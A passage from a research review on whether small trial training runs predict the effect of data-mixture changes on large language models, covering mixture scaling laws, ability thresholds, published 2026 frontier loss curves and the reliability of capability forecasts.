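This law applies to one model size and one number of training tokens. Ye and colleagues therefore extrapolate each mixture's loss to longer training and then to a larger model, and fit the law to the results. They used this method to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model did about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

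Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, skip the extrapolation. They assume that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one, so they only need to predict the order of the mixtures. One of their formulas is a weighted sum of the mixing ratios:

y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ

Here y is the loss to minimise, the x's are the mixing ratios and the ω's are fitted weights. The other formula adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts mixtures by a series of cut-offs, such as whether code makes up more than 10%. Liu and colleagues fitted both formulas to 512 models with 1 million parameters each, then predicted how 64 models with 1 billion parameters each would rank. The trees' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.88 for the weighted sum. All 512 small runs used about 2% as much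 compute as one of the large ones.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker match at that size. Results from their 1-million-parameter models had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with those from 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures, compared with about 0.89 for models of 15 million parameters or more. They also found that the "1M" models in the public RegMix code have closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain the disagreement.

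A more recent formula lets the best mixture change with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, call it CAMEL:

L = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ/(ηᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

M is the model's size, and ηᵢ is the share of the training data that involves one underlying kind of content, such as factual recall. The remaining numbers are fitted. Each kind of content has its own exponents, so some kinds can become more useful than others as the model grows.

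### How often are small runs right?

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest public test, *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. They measured performance by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

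Trial runs with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better at the larger size in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. About 60 of the 300 possible pairs were therefore predicted wrongly. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend across several sizes, but none gave better predictions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. A single-size ranking must fail when one corpus overtakes another between the small size and the large one. Such crossovers seemed frequent in their data, though they are hard to tell apart from noise.

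The choice of score mattered a great deal on some tests. On two tests of writing short Python programs, small models almost never succeed, so their accuracy doesn't show which corpus is better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a small model gave to a correct program, they could predict the better corpus about 80% of the time. The same change didn't help with two mathematics tests. They could use small models to predict which corpus would make the large model give correct solutions a higher probability, but not which would make it solve more problems.

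This is good evidence that proxy runs help with broad choices. It is much weaker evidence about thresholds, since most of the corpora were different selections of web text and the main score was an average over ten tests. Even if small models correctly rank corpus A slightly ahead of corpus B, the developer still doesn't know whether training the large model on A will make it slightly better or give it a new ability.

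Even the ranking of two datasets can depend on how the small models are trained. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. On both loss and benchmarks, the original corpus did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

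Wang and colleagues explain this with the effect of a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step lowers the loss on the test text by approximately

ηa − η²b/2

where a measures how well the training data point the model towards the test text, and b measures how far the curvature of the loss makes a large step overshoot. Take one dataset with a = 1.0 and b = 1, and another with a = 1.2 and b = 2. The second is better when η is below 0.4, and the first is better above it. At a very small learning rate only a matters, so the ranking should be stable.

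Researchers tested whether small models rank datasets in the same order as large models, using 23 versions of the training data and tuning the large models' settings separately for each one. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of the large models. At rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three model designs tested. Choosing from the small models' top few datasets at a standard rate could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best available dataset.

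Training small models at a tiny learning rate takes little compute and seems worth adopting for choosing between corpora. It is less suited to finding new abilities, because the models change very little during training and their scores mainly reflect how closely the training data resemble the test text. Adding more text about a subject would probably raise those scores steadily, even if a fully trained model learned the subject only once that text passed a certain share of the data. Wang and colleagues' large models also had at most 1 billion parameters, and every run read its data only once.

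### Tests on larger models

Li and colleagues also fitted their formula to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token. They then used it to choose a mid-training mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active. The table gives that model's weighted average score on seven benchmarks.

| Way of choosing the mixture | Average score |
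|---|---|
| Search by hand on the large model | 49.6% |
| Best mixture for a small model, unchanged | 51.4% |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 51.9% |
| An earlier law that includes model size | 52.6% |
| CAMEL | 53.2% |

All of the automatic methods beat the search by hand. Allowing for model size added up to 1.8 points, a real but modest gain.

How the best mixture changed with model size matters more for thresholds. As models grew, the best share of knowledge-rich data rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell. In a separate test on three model sizes, going from the smallest to the largest lowered the loss on knowledge data by 4.3 times as much as going from the smallest to the middle one, compared with 2.4 times for mathematics. Trials on small models therefore tend to underestimate the value of knowledge data, as one would expect if small models have little capacity to store it.

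Dai and Zheng also did well with a law that accounts for capacity. Its mixtures gave a lower loss than those from four rival formulas in all four of their settings. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* shows that such predictions can be fragile. Its formula for German text, fitted to models with 101 to 340 million parameters, explained 65% of the variation in the results of a 539-million-parameter model. Most of the formulas the paper compared with its own failed badly, even though this model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one used to fit them.

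Small trial runs can also mislead about how often to repeat data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 35-million-parameter models did better when trained for 36 passes over a set of Wikipedia-derived data than for 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies differences in repetition between small and large runs as one reason why the results of data-mixture experiments don't hold at scale. For example, a 3-billion-token trial run that draws 10% of its tokens from a 1-billion-token source uses less than a third of that source. A 10-trillion-token run with the same mixing ratio would go through the whole source 1,000 times.

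Chen and colleagues avoid this by limiting how many times a model can read each source (four in their main test). In a 10-trillion-token run, that limit would hold the 1-billion-token source to 0.04% of the mixture. A sensible limit on repetition could therefore keep a small source below its threshold.

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general difficulty that the best data mixture estimated from a fit must generalize both from tested mixtures to untested ones and from small runs to full-size ones. None of these experiments comes close to frontier scale, and Li and colleagues' final increase in scale was only eightfold.

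### A benefit that the small model can't show

Suppose again that a model with 1 billion parameters learns almost nothing from a source that makes up less than 5% of its training data, and that this critical mixing ratio is about 0.35% for a model with 10 billion. A developer is deciding whether to replace 1% of the web text with a manual and exercises for an obscure programming language, and tests the change on the smaller model. The programming scores below are invented, and the web losses come from Hoffmann's formula, with 20 tokens per parameter and a small allowance for the capacity that the new source takes up.

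| Model | Source's share | Loss on web text | Score on programs in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | none | 2.580 | 0% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1% | 2.582 | 0% |
| 10 billion parameters | none | 2.133 | 0% |
| 10 billion parameters | 1% | 2.134 | 80% |

In the proxy run, adding the source slightly hurts performance and brings no benefit. A share of 2% or 3% would give the same result, and any formula fitted to these runs would predict that the best mixture leaves the source out. Chen and colleagues suspect that the best mixtures do leave out some topics altogether, and in the proxy runs this source would look the same as those topics.

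If the developer drops the source, the large model never gains the ability. The outcome is more serious for anyone worried about surprises if the developer keeps the source for another reason or overlooks it in a much larger collection, because the large model then gains the ability even though every small run indicated that it wouldn't.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* gives direct evidence that fitted curves predict poorly near a threshold. Gu and colleagues measured how much training a 70-million-parameter model needed to recall 40% of the details in their invented biographies. They fitted curves to the results for mixing ratios of 0.3 and above, then extrapolated to lower ratios. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as much training as a power law predicted, and more than twice as much as an exponential curve did. The power law for the critical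 ratio was more reliable, and they confirmed it on both invented facts and real ones from Wikipedia.

CAMEL is based on the same idea of capacity allocation as the biography experiments, but it can't represent this failure because it assumes that the loss on every kind of content follows a power law in the capacity devoted to it. Under a power law, the first small amount of capacity lowers the loss sharply, so the best allocation always gives every kind of content some capacity. The biographies behaved differently because each additional one learned lowered the loss by about the same amount. Ye and colleagues' exponential curves can't represent a jump either, because they bend gradually.

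Small runs can also make a data change look more helpful than it is at scale, as with the quality filters that helped Mohri and colleagues' smallest model but hurt larger ones. However, it is the benefits small runs miss that could appear as sudden abilities in larger models.

### Gains that grow with scale

A small test can understate the benefit of a change even when there is no threshold at which the benefit appears. Davidson (2026) discusses improvements in training methods whose benefit grows with compute in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, a new model design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested the design only at the smaller scale might not think it worth adopting.

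Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off very rapid progress without much growth in computing hardware. If past gains came partly from using each new method with far more compute than it was invented for, they would overstate what better methods could achieve alone. Davidson thinks this bias is small because training compute doesn't grow much in a few months, which is how often Davidson guesses companies measure their progress by comparing each new model with the scaling curve of their older methods.

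The same arithmetic applies to data. If the gain in Davidson's example grows as a power of compute, it rises about 13% each time compute triples and about 2.2-fold when compute grows a thousandfold. A laboratory that re-measured the gain after each tripling would keep its estimates fairly accurate, but one that relied on a proxy run with a thousandth of the compute would badly underestimate the gain.

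Frequent measurement protects less against a threshold. In the programming example, a 1% share becomes enough at about 4 billion parameters. A laboratory could test a 3-billion-parameter model, find nothing, and see the ability in its next model at 4.5 billion. The developer would still learn what had happened soon afterwards by re-measuring, but a comparison that needs the finished model can't give advance warning. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure progress, and calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

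### Would better trial runs reveal a threshold?

The easiest improvement is to replace accuracy with a continuous score. This would reveal an ability that is growing steadily but still too weak to produce right answers, as with the Python tests in DataDecide. It wouldn't have given early warning that a model would learn the biographies, because Gu and colleagues found the same jump in the validation loss. A small model might also learn the style of a source without learning its content, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the ability will appear.

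Using several model sizes helps if the effect has begun to show in the largest of them. Li and colleagues found that a fixed budget was best used by putting most of the runs at the smallest and largest sizes, with few in between. But in the programming example, models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters would have critical ratios of about 11%, 5% and 2.3%. At a share of 1%, none of the three would learn anything, and extrapolating from them would predict the same result for a larger model.

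Raising the source's share in the small runs solves that problem. If the developer tried shares from 1% to 20% at each size, it would find the three critical ratios, and a power law fitted to them would give about 0.35% for the 10-billion-parameter model. This is the most promising remedy because the developer looks for the threshold itself and uses the one relationship that has predicted thresholds well. But testing five shares at three sizes takes 15 runs per source, or 360 runs for 24 sources, and the developer has to suspect the right source to begin with.

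The method would also miss abilities that small models can't acquire from any amount of data, such as following a long chain of reasoning that needs a lot of general knowledge. Filling 20% of a small mixture with one source makes this worse because it displaces general text. If the source is small, the model must also train on it many times. Gu and colleagues' power law might also not hold for real sources that overlap with the rest of the web.

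Running trial anneals on a checkpoint of the large model, as was done for Olmo 3, avoids the problem of model size. If the programming manual made up half of a 10-billion-token anneal, the 10-billion-parameter model would be far above its critical ratio and would probably display the ability straight away. The result would show that the model can learn from the source, but not whether a 1% share from the start of pretraining would have been enough.

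An anneal can also give a false negative. In Dong's experiments with copying, the ability never formed when the relevant data came too late in training, so a source that has no effect in an anneal might still matter if the model saw it from the beginning. Some data also affect test scores only after RL, as in the comparisons of reasoning data. Finding those effects would take a short RL run on each annealed checkpoint, which few developers would pay for with every source in a large corpus.

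## What do the published records of frontier models show?

Small trial runs aren't enough to determine how the largest models respond to new data, and until late 2026 developers published almost nothing that outsiders could use instead. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal for shared limits on training. Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. Both records track average performance over time, and neither includes the data used to train each model.

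### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measured 13 base models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

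Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of released models for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken over five years to fall as far as it does in nine months at the later rate. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

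The earlier line is nearly flat because OpenAI's base models changed so little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which was fourteen months older. Most of the fall must therefore have come in the models after GPT-5.5, and the steep line depends on a few of them.

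### Why did the loss fall faster in 2026?

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then used spare computing capacity for several larger runs. The dates fit, since gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates are that a very large run takes three or four months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, which seems fair, although the explanation relies partly on guesses about which model was which.

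If gw is right, the research progressed fairly steadily but reached finished models suddenly. A large block of new data would produce the same pattern in the published record.

Larger runs alone probably can't explain a 13% fall in loss, from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76. In Hoffmann's formula, a 13% fall would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to the floor of 1.69, which no finite amount of parameters and data could reach. The comparison is loose, because code is more predictable than web text and would have a different floor, but it suggests that OpenAI also changed how it trained its models or what it trained them on.

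Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed for pretraining. The coding company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 took. It compared the models by their loss on private code, much as OpenAI did. But Magic credits its whole pretraining recipe, which presumably includes the choice of data, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from data alone. Better data could plausibly account for a good part of OpenAI's improvement too, since the newest corpus in Patel and Han's experiments cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold.

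Some of the bend could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's average loss per token on a 1,000-token file is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 1.01. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early line look too flat. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

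The test text is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores together and wouldn't by itself bend the curve. But a small sample of one company's code could still favour some models over others.

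Newer models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code even if they were no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as an example of the unglamorous choices that may bring some future gains. If OpenAI raised that share, the change in data would explain part of the fall in loss, but it might also have raised the loss on other text, as more code did for web text in the proxy-run example.

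These explanations could all be true, and the record doesn't isolate the effect of data because it has one loss per model, plotted against a date. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would at least distinguish bigger runs from more efficient ones. To isolate the effect of data, OpenAI would have to train the same model with the same compute on an old corpus and a new one.

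### Anthropic's curve bends less

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses from Claude 1 onward in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the curve's shape is comparable with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. So an Anthropic model with a lower loss than an OpenAI model isn't necessarily better at prediction.

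According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account, since a company that never stalled would have had less catching up to do. The same pattern would also be expected if OpenAI's tokenizer change had flattened the early part of its curve.

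The latest points on Anthropic's curve are three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. According to the same article, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, in many cases far less. That is at most about 300 times GPT-3's training compute. Efficiency must therefore have mattered a lot, but his remark doesn't show how compute changed between successive models or how much of the efficiency came from data.

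### Similar losses, very different scores

Capability indices merge the results of many benchmarks into one score. Kaplan's comparison uses AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. The table combines losses and AECI scores from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with ECI scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
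|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scores 22 AECI points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. The main difference is that o3, like o1, is a reasoning model, trained with RL to write out long working before it answers. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

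Pretraining loss doesn't reflect progress from RL, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is a less reliable measure of finished models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, but Epoch scores them at 137.6 and 158.7.

Pretraining data may still have contributed to the gains from RL in these comparisons. In experiments by Akter and colleagues, adding a small set of reasoning data to pretraining left a model's average score after pretraining unchanged but gave it an advantage after fine-tuning. A change too small to show up in the loss on code could have helped later training in the same way.

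### When did capability scores speed up?

The capability indices do have a bend, but it came in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers looked for acceleration in four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
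- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve will always match past data well, so they judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early models only, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

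Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For any single measure, several other accelerating curves fit about as well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than of its current speed.

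WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that RL hasn't targeted this setting. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Epoch can't tell which change mattered most, because more RL, more computing during answering and longer reasoning all arrived within a few months.

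In a later analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

This industry-wide trend may hide differences between companies. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's scores roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale RL for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research.

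The shape of that bend is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways. The points fit quite well with a jump at Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected a jump with no change in slope. Telling a jump from a change in slope takes more models than either company has released, and even if there were a clear jump at Mythos, model size would be an obvious possible cause.

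### No matching break in 2026

Techkoll, citing a METR research note of 5 December, reports that OpenAI's base-model loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) bends at that point. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, who wrote the note, thought one might have expected a bend, since base-model loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

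Earlier models give a rough estimate of how much the fall in loss might have raised the ECI. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by about 13 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by about 9. That is a gain of about 1.7 to 3.2 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add roughly 25 to 50 points a year, well above the 14 that Epoch measured. Other improvements contributed to the earlier gains, so the true effect of the loss should be smaller.

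The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. One model might gain a lot from writing 50,000 tokens of working before it answers, while another gains little. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between better token use and lower loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Suppose that in 2025 better token use added 12 index points and lower loss added 2, and that in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, although the loss had started to fall much faster.

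This explanation fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 very well, because the two models differ almost entirely in how they use output tokens. It is less convincing for 2026, because gains from token use would have had to slow by about as much as gains from loss sped up. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. One test would be to score all the models again with the same tight limit on output tokens, which should reveal a bend in 2026 if the explanation is right.

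Timing may also explain part of the mismatch. Epoch's trend data stop on 1 September, and GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so much of the fall in loss came too late to affect most of the models in those data. Epoch's line extrapolates to 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 for a new leading model. A single strong release in the autumn could hardly have established a break in the trend. The indices may also be losing precision at the top of their range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

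### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models is independent of loss. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

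At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). This was 52% as fast (35% to 75%) as the rise in the best open-weight scores, which was 13.3 points a year over the same period. Roughly half of the improvement was associated with lower loss, and the rest came from RL and everything else that changed over time.

That second half could include the effect of data, because the release date is a proxy for anything that improved from year to year. A developer might have added agent records or worked solutions that raised benchmark scores more than they lowered the loss on ordinary text. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed frontier models.

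Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mix of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and using one rather than another made little difference to the result. Loss on code therefore seems to be a fair guide to loss in general, at least for open-weight models.

### Could a threshold show up in these records?

The closest thing to a threshold in these records is Pachocki's observation that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. This resembles the finding in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some scores stay near chance until the loss falls below a certain level. But Pachocki's observation comes from a single model, which was also trained with RL and presumably wrote long chains of reasoning. Solving an open problem is also an all-or-nothing test, so steady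 improvement in the underlying skills could look like a sudden start. o3 and GPT-4o show that a given loss doesn't determine what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

A narrow ability would hardly affect the average loss. If each new skill lowered it by about 0.000003, as in the quantization example, it would take about 300 skills to change the third decimal place, the last one published, and about 30,000 to lower the loss by 0.1. The steep fall in 2026 must therefore reflect improvement on a great many tokens. The average would be the same whether many skills appeared together or many improved gradually at a faster pace.

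The indices blur single abilities for another reason. Epoch's mathematics index assumes that a model's chance of answering question j correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's overall ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each model gets only one θ, which has to account for its results on every question. If a model suddenly learned a method that 5 questions out of 200 require, its θ would rise a little, and the formula would treat the rest of the improvement on those 5 questions as error.

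These records can show breaks in averages over time. They contain one clear break in capability scores, in 2024, when the loss hardly changed, and one in OpenAI's loss, in 2026, when the capability indices kept rising without a matching change in slope. Neither break is evidence for a data-driven threshold, because the data were never the only thing that changed. The long flat stretches aren't evidence against one either, since a model could have gained a dangerous skill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 without any visible effect on OpenAI's curve. A more informative record would give, for checkpoints of the same model, the loss on many separate kinds of text and the amount of each kind in the training data.

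## How far can capability forecasts be trusted when the data change?

Forecasters usually predict a model's loss from its training compute, then use the loss to predict its performance on a task. If the training data change, the task forecast can be badly wrong even when the loss forecast is almost exactly right.

### Predicting loss, then success

The first step uses a formula like Hoffmann's, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b for N parameters and D training tokens, fitted to smaller models. The second step often uses an S-shaped curve:

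success rate = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steep the curve is. The table uses Hoffmann's fitted numbers and an invented task with L₀ = 2.00 and k = 15.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.580 | 0.02% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.133 | 12% |
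| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.912 | 79% |

A forecaster who has trained only the two smaller models can't reliably predict the largest model's score. Curves with k = 10 and k = 25 can both match the second model's 12%, and both put the smallest model below 0.2%, which is too low to distinguish from zero with a test of a few hundred questions. But for the largest model, the k = 10 curve predicts 55% and the k = 25 curve predicts 97%.

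Some forecasters use the loss on the test questions instead of the loss on general text. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper about this approach, warns that the numbers fitted for one model and one benchmark don't carry over to others.

### Loss thresholds on a fixed corpus

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's abilities can be unpredictable even when its loss is predictable. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 1% below 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. By Hoffmann's formula, overall loss would fall by only about 4% between the last two sizes. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on it to a single day's weather, which varies far more than seasonal averages do.

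They also note that developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to give the model the right input. The second step of a forecast works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

Other researchers found a more regular pattern when they plotted scores against loss instead of model size, with models of different sizes following the same curve. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of a single English and Chinese corpus, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K in both languages), all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

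This is useful to a forecaster, who only has to work out when a model's loss will reach 2.2. But the method works only if the corpus stays the same, because pretraining loss is an average over the text in the corpus. If a model has a loss of 2.4 on web text and 1.2 on code, its average loss is 2.28 when code makes up 10% of the text and 2.04 when code makes up 30%. The larger share of code brings the average below 2.2 even though the model hasn't improved at anything. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses on different corpora aren't directly comparable, and suggest measuring every model on the same public text.

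### When a new corpus moves the curve

Measuring every model on the same text makes the losses comparable, but the loss at which an ability appears, L₀, can still change with the training data. In the invented example, suppose the developer replaces some web text with worked solutions to similar tasks, and the 10-billion-parameter model still reaches a loss of 2.133 on ordinary text. If L₀ moves from 2.00 to 2.20, the model succeeds 73% of the time instead of 12%. Under Hoffmann's formula, achieving the same improvement by lowering the loss instead would require more than 50 times the compute.

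*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that such shifts happen. The study compared over 6,000 checkpoints to see how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Switching between three pretraining corpora changed this relationship substantially, while model size and training settings hardly affected it. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, made little difference. A forecaster can therefore expect similar results from two models with the same loss if they trained on the same data, but equal loss is a much weaker guide when their data differ.

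Forecasts of accuracy can also fail when the training data change. OpenLLaMA V1 and V2 are two series of open models that differ only in their training corpus. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues measured the loss of both on the same held-out web text. The V2 models began to beat guessing on MMLU and a commonsense test at a higher loss than the V1 models did, so a forecast based on the V1 curve would have predicted V2's improvement too late.

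Both comparisons use only a few complete corpora, so neither shows a data-driven threshold. The curve might shift gradually as the data change from one corpus to another. But a forecaster who sees only the old corpus and the new one would make the same error whether the shift was gradual or abrupt.

The choice of held-out text can also change which pretraining corpus looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

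### How often do the fits fail?

Lourie, Hu and Cho also checked how often scores follow a predictable trend. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula closely. On the rest, scores got worse as loss fell, rose and fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or jumped.

Sudden jumps were only one of the five kinds of failure counted in the 61% failure rate, so that figure overstates how often abilities appeared suddenly. Some failures also came from the experimental set-up. A yes-or-no test showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but did show one in another group with a wider range of losses. A common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another. Before extrapolating a task's trend, a forecaster should therefore check that it has been stable in the developer's own models.

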